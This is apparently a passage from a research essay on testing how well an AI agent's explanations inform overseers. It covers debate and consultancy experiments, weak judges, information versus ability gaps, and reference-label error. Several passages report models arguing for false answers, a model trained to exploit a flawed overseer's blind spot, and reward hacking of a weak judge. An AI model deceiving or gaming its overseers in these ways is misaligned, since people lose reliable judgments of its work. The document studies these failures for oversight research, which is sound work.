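QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them old science fiction stories. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, describe how they produced it:

1. Twenty-two writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read whole articles and wrote ten questions on each, with four possible answers per question. Two writers worked on every article.
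2. Five people tried each question at speed. They had 40 seconds to skim or search the article and five more to answer.
3. Another three or five people read the whole article with no time limit and answered the questions. They also said whether each question had a single best answer.
4. The researchers took the majority answer of the untimed readers as the label. They dropped questions that had no majority answer, and questions that most of these readers considered ambiguous or unanswerable. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions.

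A question counts as hard if most of the people who answered quickly got it wrong, and almost exactly half the questions meet this definition. Writers earned a bonus for questions that were hard for hurried readers but clear to careful ones.

The label therefore records the answer most careful readers gave, on questions that most of them thought had one answer. A question could keep its label even if two of its five readers disagreed with it. Readers may also have disagreed more than their votes show, because the untimed readers earned a bonus for matching the majority. That gave anyone with an unusual interpretation a reason to choose the popular answer instead.

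Pang and colleagues checked the labels by having three new readers answer each of 367 questions. The majority answer matched the label on 97.0% of the easier questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. So even among readers who had read everything, the majority answer differed from the label on about one hard question in nine.

The researchers were right to drop ambiguous questions from a reading test, but a test of deference queries may need similar questions. Careful people who know all the facts still disagree about the version of the clinic case that depends on a promise, and a filter like this one would probably remove it. The label also doesn't show how the particular judge in a later experiment would have answered after reading the story, because nobody asked that judge.

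### Human judges who could not read the story

The first experiments hid the story only partly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one, each with up to three quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Their accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations added, and 68–72% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. The quotations helped, but adding arguments brought no further improvement. Workers also tended to choose whichever answer had more quotations, which is a warning against judging an explanation by how much evidence it cites.

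In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes with the story. Judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the quotations alone and 72.2% after reading the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

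In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judge, who saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations that the software had verified as genuine. Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them from its debate team, served as debaters and judges. In 91% of the debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%, so judges could rarely tell the answer from the question alone. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one person argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

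Some of the remaining errors came from the labels. Debaters, who had read the stories, rated the answers labeled correct and called 10% of them arguable and 3% probably or definitely wrong. Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters and consultants. Their 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

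| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Quotations or question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | 72–74% | not tested | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | none | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | none | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The third column shows accuracy with quotations in the first two experiments and with the question alone in the last. Arguments seem to help when judges have no other way to learn what happened in the story, but well-chosen quotations may be enough when judges can look for themselves.

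For deference queries, the consultancy results matter more than the debate results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. The office manager likewise hears from one agent, with nobody else there to mention what it left out. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 52% of the mistakes in consultancies with human consultants occurred because the judge failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. But an agent that explains a case honestly should do better than those consultants, because the experimenters made them argue for the wrong answer half the time.

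A judge can also do well in such an experiment without learning the hidden fact. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that its lies were clumsy enough to reveal which answer was false. Similarly, a manager who rejects a plan because the agent's story sounds strange may make the right decision without knowing what the folder holds. Experimenters can check for this by asking managers which fact they relied on.

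### People who already have an opinion

An overseer may well hold beliefs about a topic before hearing any arguments, such as an office manager who thinks old backup stores are full of junk. Experiments with obscure science fiction stories can't test the effect of such beliefs, because nobody has an opinion about the story before reading it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied people who did have prior beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the wider topic. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote the arguments.

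Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments across all their experiments with people. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy showed no sign of improvement with a single consultant, at 51.3% before and 48.8% afterwards. Accuracy after debate was far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments had no source text to quote, so judges had to weigh one assertion against another.

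*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their own view, language models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. False arguments were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. However, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In a test with fictional stories, every judge starts with little confidence. Such a test can represent a manager who has never thought about the folder, but it can't show how well an explanation corrects a manager who is confidently mistaken.

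In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that debate succeeds with hidden stories partly because the debaters fetch evidence, since debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. When they gave model judges full access to coding and logic problems, debate improved on consultancy in only three of five pairings of models. An explanation for a manager with an information gap mostly has to supply evidence, but a manager with an ability gap needs more than that.

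### When a language model is the overseer

A language model keeps no memory from one run to the next, so unlike a person, it can decide the same case twice without the first decision affecting the second. Researchers can give it the explanation and record its decision, then start a new run and give it all the facts to get its informed decision.

Khan and colleagues ran their model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, in this way. It was right 48% of the time with only the question and two answers, 54% with a consultant, 76% with a debate and 92.5% with the whole story. Because the same model judged with the debate and with the story, researchers can compare its decisions question by question and calculate the exact match score. With only the averages, the formula for comparing two groups would put the score anywhere from about 68% to 83%.

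The model still disagreed with the label on 7.5% of the questions after receiving the story. These disagreements count as the judge's errors if researchers want to know whether a debate leads to the right answer. But the model's own answer with the full story, even where it is wrong, is the better reference for testing whether the debate informed this overseer. Researchers should decide which they are measuring before scoring.

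Repeated runs can also answer questions that researchers can't answer with people. For example, a researcher can give a model three facts about the clinic in all six possible orders and see how often the decision changes. Because models can give different answers to identical inputs, running each condition several times helps separate the effect of the facts from chance.

Supplying a fact doesn't guarantee that the model will take it in, though. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested nine models that judge written reasoning about images. They inserted a false claim about an image into the text, then edited the image to make the claim true. A judge that uses the image should now change its verdict. Their score subtracts the verdict changes caused by a harmless alteration:

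score = (share of verdicts that change after the edit) − (share that change after a harmless alteration)

If 60% of verdicts change after the edit and 10% change after the harmless alteration, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 could mean that the judge ignored the image or failed to notice the edit. Llama-3.2-Vision scored 0.00 on one set of 22 science questions, but with the original images it rated the true version of the text above the false one every time, so it was clearly using them. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend reporting the first score only alongside this second check. A researcher who gives a model overseer the full contents of the clinic's store should similarly ask it, in a separate run, what the oddly named folder contains. If it can't answer, it did not make its decision with full information.

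The opposite problem is that a model may already know the hidden fact. Many of QuALITY's stories are freely available online, so a model may have read them in training. Without the story, the GPT-4-Turbo judge did no better than chance, which suggests that it could neither remember the answers nor guess them from the wording. But *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that a model judge scored 67.2% on two-choice questions without seeing the story or any arguments. After training, a judge that did read the arguments scored 77.7%, about 28 percentage points above chance. A judge could get about 17 of those points with no information about the story. Khan and colleagues used only hard questions, which may be why their judge couldn't guess. In any hidden-fact experiment, an easy way to measure this problem is to test the judge with no explanation at all.

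### Artificial sandwiching and deliberately flawed overseers

*Artificial sandwiching* replaces the non-experts in Cotra's sandwiching design with a weaker model, or with one that is given only a small part of the material. Researchers can then test a new style of explanation in hours, whereas recruiting people and running the experiment can take weeks.

The weaker model can score well as an overseer by trusting the stronger one completely. If the agent's recommendation is correct in 95% of the clinic cases, a model overseer that approves every recommendation scores 95% without understanding any of them. The experimenters therefore have to include enough cases in which the agent recommends wrongly, either because it lacks a fact or because they have instructed it to mislead.

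Model overseers may also respond differently from people. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop was not statistically significant. Debate helped people, but someone who had tested the format only on Claude Sonnet 4 might have abandoned it. Models are useful for finding faults in a test before people take it, but their scores poorly predict how office managers would do.

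A still simpler overseer is a short computer program with a known flaw. Researchers tested this with a version of Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a clue that should point to the good words and away from the bad ones. The flawed overseer skipped some of the bad words when it judged a clue, while a reference overseer checked them all. The researchers trained a language model to earn high marks from the flawed overseer and low marks from the reference. The model learned to give much worse clues, yet its marks from the flawed overseer barely fell.

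In this game, the reference is the same overseer without its flaw, which is as close to an informed decision as an experiment can get. Researchers could measure how much each kind of flaw mattered and which help made up for it. People's flaws are harder to isolate, because researchers can't, for example, compare an office manager who skims long lists with an otherwise identical manager who reads every line.

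### Designs closer to a real deference query

Deciding whether an agent may delete something is more like a coding task than like reading a story and picking one of two answers. Researchers can take a programming task with complete written requirements and automatic tests, then remove one requirement that the tests depend on. For example, the full task might be to write a clean-up script that never touches folders from before 2015, and the agent's version would leave out the date. A *simulated user*, a language model playing the customer, is given the missing requirement and answers the agent's questions. The tests then check whether the finished script respects the date, so nobody has to judge the quality of the conversation.

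This design tests whether the agent notices a gap and asks about it. A deference query must also tell the person relevant facts that only the agent knows. To test both, the experimenters can split the decisive facts between the simulated user and the agent. The user knows that the clinic took over another practice and must keep its records, while the agent knows that one folder has no duplicate. The user can decide correctly only if the agent describes the folder well enough for the user to connect it to those records. Since the user is a model, the experimenters can also run it with both facts and confirm that it then refuses the deletion.

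Experimenters should check such a task before using it. An agent given the complete requirements should pass the tests. If it fails, the task may be too hard. An agent that never asks questions should usually fail, because otherwise the missing detail is too easy to guess. The simulated user also shouldn't reveal the detail in reply to a vague question, since that would make a poor question look like a good one.

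For human managers, the experimenters can build two mock stores that are identical except for one fact. In one store the folder is the only copy, and in the other it has a duplicate. Each manager sees one of them, along with an explanation in the style under test. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Managers who refuse when the folder is the only copy | Managers who refuse when it has a duplicate | Difference |
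|---|---|---|---|
| First style of explanation | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| Second style of explanation | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The second style prevents more losses, but mostly by frightening managers into refusing everything. The difference between the two columns shows how much managers' decisions depend on the fact itself, and a manager who always refuses adds nothing to that difference.

### When the fact does not settle the decision

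A hidden-fact label depends on the assumption that everyone who knew the fact would make the same decision. This is safe when the fact is that deletion would destroy the only copy of legally protected records, but it fails when people who agree on the fact differ in how much risk they will accept.

Suppose the hidden fact is that the folder does have a duplicate, but on an ageing disk with a 2% chance of failing before anyone copies it. One manager will accept up to a 3% chance of losing the files, and another will accept only 0.5%. With the risk fully explained, the first approves the deletion and the second refuses. Whichever answer the experimenters chose as the label, they would count one well-informed manager as wrong. Both managers would approve if the chance of failure were 0.1%, and refuse if it were 10%. A hidden probability therefore settles the decision only if it is above or below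 the limits of nearly everyone who might make it.

The two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues shows how strongly the penalty for a mistake affects decisions. Judges could decline to answer, and at first the payments made this worthwhile only if they were less than 60% sure. The researchers then raised the threshold to 75%. Among judges who saw the story and quotations but no arguments, the share of questions they declined rose from 8.0% to 23.0% in the first round. Correct answers fell from 74.8% to 63.3%, and wrong answers fell from 17.1% to 13.7%. The judges were responding sensibly to a higher penalty, but a researcher who counted only correct answers would conclude that they had become worse. Unlike a fully informed manager, these judges were unsure of the facts. But a manager who knows that the disk has a 2% chance of failing faces the same kind of choice, because full information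 still leaves the outcome uncertain.

In that experiment, the payments determined how cautious the judges ought to be, whereas real overseers bring their own standards. Michael and colleagues recognise a similar limit in their work, where judges facing an ambiguous question had to guess which answer the question writer had in mind. The researchers note that for a real user, the right reading would depend on that person's situation, values and goals, which the AI system would have to know or ask about.

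Experimenters can avoid the problem by telling participants how much risk to accept, for example that the clinic tolerates at most a 1% chance of losing records. The label is then definite, but the test measures only whether managers understood the fact and applied the rule. Experimenters can instead use only facts that would settle the matter for almost anyone. Managers then still decide by their own values, but the test leaves out close decisions, and an agent that asks when it is unsure will probably ask about many of those.

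### Cheap labels and costly cases

Once a hidden-fact task exists, its labels can be reused for free. QuALITY cost $9.10 per question, including work on questions the researchers later dropped, or about $61,000 for the whole set. Any number of judges can then answer those questions after any style of explanation, whereas an extended judge's label serves only one overseer. Judging still takes a lot of work, and annotators in the experiments by Khan and colleagues spent over a thousand hours on it.

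Designing the cases takes most of the effort. A convincing mock clinic needs hundreds of plausible folders, a storage contract and some correspondence, all consistent with the planted fact. One stray email suggesting that someone has already copied the records could make the label wrong. Even carefully checked tasks contain such mistakes. *L-Eval* (2023), a test for models that read long documents, reused 202 questions from QuALITY and had to correct or delete some that had errors. Before using a mock store, the experimenters should give its full contents to a few people who haven't seen the label and ask what they would decide.

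The cases also become less useful over time, because later models may train on a mock store once experimenters publish it, and people who take part more than once learn what kinds of facts the experimenters like to hide. Changing the names and dates makes memorised answers less helpful, but only new cases stop participants from learning the pattern.

Another bias comes from building each case around a single clue. *L-Eval* reports that a reader could answer most QuALITY questions from a few extracted paragraphs. Even for hard questions, the untimed readers said only 26.1% of the time that answering required a third or more of the article. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story and were still right 84% of the time. Such tasks reward explanations that quote one telling passage. At the clinic, the missing duplicate and the takeover mean little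 separately, and an agent good at quoting might report one without connecting it to the other. Experimenters can make the task more realistic by spreading the decisive information across several documents.

People also behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A manager who expects researchers to have hidden something will be suspicious of every oddly named folder, and no patient will suffer if the manager is wrong. Making most of the cases routine requests with nothing hidden gives participants less reason to expect a trick. Letting them reply in their own words also helps, because a choice between "approve" and "refuse" doesn't record that a manager would have asked to see the folder first.

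## Whether missing information can stand in for missing ability

Hidden-fact tasks withhold information from judges who could have used it. Researchers often use them to study a harder question, which is how overseers will cope when an AI system can reason about a case in ways they can't follow. The argument for doing so is that overseers will increasingly judge systems that understand more about a case than they do. It assumes that hiding a story from a judge creates the same imbalance on a small scale. If so, a style of explanation that leads these judges to the right answer should also work for overseers of more capable AI.

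The weak step is the assumption that the two imbalances are the same. Showing a judge a passage they haven't seen closes an *information gap*, but more material may barely help a judge with an *ability gap*, who can't follow the reasoning, as with the non-experts who searched the web for answers to GPQA's science questions. Khan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. In their experiments, strong and weak models differ "only in access to information", whereas future models may also reason better or have other skills that their judges lack.

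The clinic could face either problem. Suppose the agent asks to run a clean-up script on the backup store and attaches all 60 lines of it. One line makes the script treat any folder with an unreadable name as empty, so it would delete the old practice's records. The office manager can't program, so they could read every line, with no deadline, and still approve the script.

### What "fully informed" means for someone who can't follow

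When an overseer lacks only information, the informed decision is well defined, and researchers can check it. They tell the manager that the folder is the only copy, confirm that the manager has understood, and record the decision. The manager's values and abilities stay the same.

The script has no such simple reference. If researchers show the manager the whole script and record the approval, the reference contains the mistake the test should detect. If they instead imagine a manager who can program, that manager would refuse, but would no longer be quite the same overseer. Someone who has spent years writing software may trust scripts less and insist on backups, so their refusal could reflect new attitudes as well as new understanding.

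Researchers can sometimes avoid this by stating the consequence as a fact: "This script will delete the only copy of the old practice's records." The manager knows what to do with that fact, so supplying the information makes up for the missing ability. But someone has to establish the consequence without relying on the agent, for instance by running the script on a copy of the store. If only the agent can work out what the script will do, a manager who accepts its conclusion is trusting the agent, and any error in that conclusion carries over to the reference.

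The earlier definition of sufficient information is limited because it covers only the facts that someone could establish at the time. For a 60-line script, those facts include what the script will do. But if no person can analyse or test a plan, they may not include its most important consequence. If they don't, "what the overseer would decide knowing all the facts" no longer describes a good decision.

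### The case for hidden passages

Researchers hide passages from judges for practical reasons. The answer labels are reliable, since Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Real people can serve as judges as long as they haven't read the story. Experimenters can also adjust the information gap by revealing more or less of the text. It is much harder to find people who lack exactly one skill, or to make a language model behave as if it lacked one.

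Dan Valentine, a co-author of the study by Khan and colleagues, defended the use of hidden information in an online reply to a critic who had called the domain narrow. Valentine agreed with the criticism and wanted results from other domains, but called QuALITY "a great testbed for debate" and hidden information "a pretty good setup for this now". The team had first tried tasks with nothing hidden, using GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Debates mostly added noise on tasks that GPT-4 already answered well alone, and on tasks it answered badly, it couldn't argue well either. Valentine didn't regard these failures as strong evidence, because the team had spent only a few weeks on the attempts.

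Valentine also said that once GPT-5 existed, researchers could have it debate in front of a GPT-4 judge, with nothing hidden, on tasks where GPT-5 was much better. If the debates didn't improve GPT-4's answers, Valentine would think less of debate.

This is a good defence of using hidden passages to test whether an explanation conveys what the agent knows. In the folder case, the manager needs only that knowledge. The defence gives much less reason to expect the same explanation to work for the script.

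### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They object that hiding the text limits the judge artificially, and that the gap between people and very capable AI will probably extend to mathematics, logic and other skills. They therefore tested nine tasks, with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, the judge had everything the debaters had. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the sixth combined text with images.

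Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, was the debater throughout, and four models of varying strength were judges. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone. In the hidden-text tasks, a judge answering alone did not see the text.

| Judge | Debate on hidden-text tasks | Debate on the five text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better | worse |
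| GPT-3.5 | better | better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. When no text was hidden from them, these two judges gained little or nothing from debate. GPT-3.5's improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when given the text, so even the weaker models could use the missing information.

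The judges' mistakes also had different causes. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of their human judges' wrong verdicts, while a judge's invalid leap of logic contributed to only 2%. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts by Gemini Pro 1.5 on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles in which nothing is hidden from the judge. The judge's own logical errors caused 11 of them, although the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw. This isn't a controlled comparison, since people and models may err differently. But it fits the distinction between missing information and missing ability, because the human judges mostly lacked the right evidence, while the model often had the right argument and failed to use it.

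Another of their comparisons is closer to a deference query, because a single AI consultant argued for the answer it had chosen. Judges were about as convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

### A calculator for one side

A gap can also come from tools. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave some AI agents a calculator for 100 school mathematics problems, while the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had none. A tool gap can be as easy to close as an information gap, since researchers can give the judge the tool or its results.

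Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also criticise how researchers compare methods. An improvement on a hidden-text task may show only that the debaters delivered evidence. They propose measuring how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₀)

p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an agent argues for it, and p₀ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an agent argues for that. If the judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference ln p₁ − ln p₀ is about 0.29. If the judge believes both equally, the difference is 0, even if the judge is usually right because most agents are honest.

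The experiment used a version of the score based on squared errors, which works out to 2 × (p₁ − p₀). Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and the judge's unaided beliefs scored 1.24. Questioning a single persuasive consultant scored only 0.28 to 0.37, much worse than no help at all, because the judge believed honest consultants just 14 to 18 percentage points more than lying ones. These averages include agents without the calculator, so they don't show how much the calculator mattered.

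### Non-programmers judging code

A project at New York University tried to create a real ability gap with human judges. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who couldn't program saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. No information was hidden from the judges, and they could search the web. The labels were reliable because the code itself determines the answer. In each pilot, the judges completed ten debates and ten consultancies.

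| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot: easier questions, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
| Second pilot: harder questions, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 correct | 9 of 10 correct |

Consultancy had a higher combined score than debate (19 out of 20 against 16), but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. The project's postmortem attributes the result to the set-up. The consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer, so judges should often have been persuaded by the wrong ones, and their high accuracy showed that the AI models were poor liars. One consultant defended a wrong output by appealing to the function's "metaphorical" meaning. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for the wrong answer if its instructions hinted at deception. On the harder questions, the models arguing for the right answer also made many mistakes. The postmortem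 therefore calls the setting invalid and doesn't count the result against debate.

Another problem, suggested by the judges' comments, is that the ability gap was sometimes small. One judge worked through the computation step by step and reached an answer unaided. Others picked the side that contradicted itself less, which requires no understanding of code. Some web searches did show a lack of skill. Judges entered only the name of a variable, unaware that the programmer had made it up, so a person with an ability gap may not know what to look up.

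Carro and colleagues also tested people on unfamiliar technologies, without hiding a text from them. When participants were at least 75% confident after a debate, they were correct 74% of the time. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, where judges could rely on verified quotations, judges at a similar confidence threshold were correct 94% of the time. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the quotations, but confidence measured on hidden-text tasks may be a poor guide to other kinds of oversight.

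### When a critic helps a weak judge

By 2026, models were strong enough for researchers to run something close to Valentine's proposed test. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a problem and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and no information was hidden. On the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution.

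*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A judge who approved every Opus 4.6 solution to the logic puzzles would be right about 61% of the time but score only 0.38.

| Task and models (solver / judge) | Solution only | Solver also defends it | Critic added |
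|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic: Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

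For deference queries, the middle column matters most because it shows what happens when one agent explains its own proposal. In mathematics, all three judges did 7 to 11 points worse with this explanation than with the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues found from the transcripts that the explanation led judges to agree with wrong answers. With a critic, judges did better than with the solution alone by 15 points or more in three rows and by 5 in a fourth. In the other rows, the critic made little difference or made judges worse.

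In the code and logic experiments, a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the reviewed transcripts that had a critic and a correct verdict, the judges who benefited had done their own checking at least 91% of the time, compared with 16–53% for the other two judges. This explanation is plausible but needs more testing, because it rests on only five pairings.

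The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of each outcome. In the first, a program had to build a tree from a given number of points, with branch sizes that added up to a given total. The judge had accepted the program after trying the sample inputs. The critic pointed out that with three points the smallest possible total is 5, yet the program accepted 3. The judge could check that and changed its verdict. In the second, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly claimed that the code had a special rule for zero and approved the program.

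So an explanation can sometimes get around an ability gap by replacing a judgment the overseer can't make with a smaller one they can. The manager, for example, might run the script on a copy of the store and then look for a particular folder. But the judges still depended heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen model's judge had a recall, a measure of how many solutions it classified correctly, of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop may be because critics make more mistakes on harder problems.

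*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a similar benefit during training. A model that learned mathematics from a weaker judge's verdicts soon began to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer and closed 45% of the performance gap. But without limits on the model and the critic, the critic might also learn to exploit the judge.

### Giving the judge all the facts

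Researchers can find out which gap a test measures by giving some judges all the facts and counting how many errors remain. The errors that remain reflect the ability gap, and any further errors that judges make after reading only the explanation reflect information it failed to convey:

errors after the explanation = (errors after the explanation − errors with all the facts) + errors with all the facts

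In an invented example, researchers randomly divide managers into groups and give each group the same 100 cases about folders and 100 about scripts. The table shows the average number of wrong decisions:

| Invented numbers | After the explanation | With all the facts | Information not conveyed | Ability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder cases | 22 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| Script cases | 30 | 27 | 3 | 27 |

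The error totals after the explanation are fairly similar, at 22 for folders and 30 for scripts, but the remedies differ. An explanation that conveyed every relevant fact could prevent 18 of the folder errors but only 3 of the script errors, leaving 27. If another group is also told what each script did when the researchers ran it on a copy of the store, and makes only 5 script errors, then 22 of the 27 came from being unable to work out what the scripts would do. Researchers could correct those errors by stating the consequences.

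The same calculation can be done for Khan and colleagues' results with a model judge. The judge's error rate after a debate was about 24%. About 17 points of that came from information the debate didn't convey, and at most 7.5 came from a lack of ability, since wrong labels may account for some of those. Their task mostly tested an information gap, as they intended.

The diagnostic needs labels that don't come from the judge, such as the result of running the script. If researchers used the judge's own fully informed decision as the reference, the remaining error would be zero by definition, however little the judge had understood. The cases also need answers that don't depend on the judge's values, and the judge needs the facts in a usable form and enough time to read them.

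Sometimes judges will make fewer errors after the explanation than with all the facts, which makes the information term negative. The explanation may have done some of the reasoning for them, or they may have trusted an agent that was usually right. Cases where the agent's recommendation was wrong can help distinguish these two possibilities, because judges who merely trusted the agent will approve nearly all of the wrong recommendations.

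## How errors in the reference distort results, and what accuracy costs

A reference judgment will contain some errors whichever method researchers use. For yes-or-no decisions, a short calculation shows how much random errors hide a real difference between two explanations, and how large shared errors must be before the worse explanation ranks first.

Let *a* be the probability that the manager's decision after reading an explanation matches their informed decision, and let *r* be the probability that the reference judgment matches it. The manager and the reference agree when both match the informed decision. They also agree when both miss it, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, then

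observed agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Suppose one explanation leads managers to the right decision 80% of the time, and the reference is right 85% of the time. In 100 cases, both will be right in about 68 and both wrong in about 3, so the observed score is 71%. A better explanation that leads managers to the right decision 90% of the time scores 78%, so the real difference of 10 percentage points is measured as 7.

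### How much of a real difference survives

The same formula can be written as

observed agreement = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)a

Each point of real improvement therefore adds only 2r − 1 points to the score, which is 0.7 when r = 0.85. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same factor for comparisons between two computer classifiers. At r = 0.5 the factor is zero, so the score cannot show which explanation is better, however many cases are tested. The formula also limits the score to r, even for a manager who always makes the informed decision.

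A smaller difference takes more cases to detect. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, and for a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two observed rates, the number of cases needed per group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Accuracy of the reference (r) | Score when a = 0.8 | Score when a = 0.9 | Observed difference | Cases per group |
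|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 196 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 86% | 9 points | 288 |
| 0.90 | 74% | 82% | 8 points | 417 |
| 0.85 | 71% | 78% | 7 points | 604 |
| 0.75 | 65% | 70% | 5 points | 1,374 |

These figures assume that decisions are independent. If each manager decides 50 cases, some of the variation comes from differences between managers, so the experiment needs to be larger. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for differences between raters made results look less significant and raised the budget needed to establish them.

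Researchers who know r can reverse the formula. With a score of 0.71 and r = 0.85, they get a = (0.71 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70 = 0.8. Dividing by 0.70 recovers the true size of a difference but magnifies chance variation by the same factor, so the experiment still needs 604 cases per group.

Shrinkage is more dangerous when researchers want to show that two explanations are about equally good. Suppose they will accept a shorter explanation if it loses at most 8 points of accuracy. With r = 0.85, a real loss of 10 points looks like 7, so the shorter explanation passes. *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes* examines the same problem in simulated vaccine trials, where inaccurate infection tests can inflate the chance that a new vaccine passes as no worse than the old one.

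An average r can also hide large differences between cases. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, used 500 chest X-rays, each labelled by five radiologists, and scored three other radiologists against the majority. When the five had agreed, the three were right about 95% of the time. When the five had split three to two, the three were right 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weak AI model can look as good as a specialist on such cases. For one finding, the models trailed the radiologists by more than 22 points on the X-rays with full agreement but were slightly ahead on those with split votes. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement.

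### When the overseer and the reference make the same mistakes

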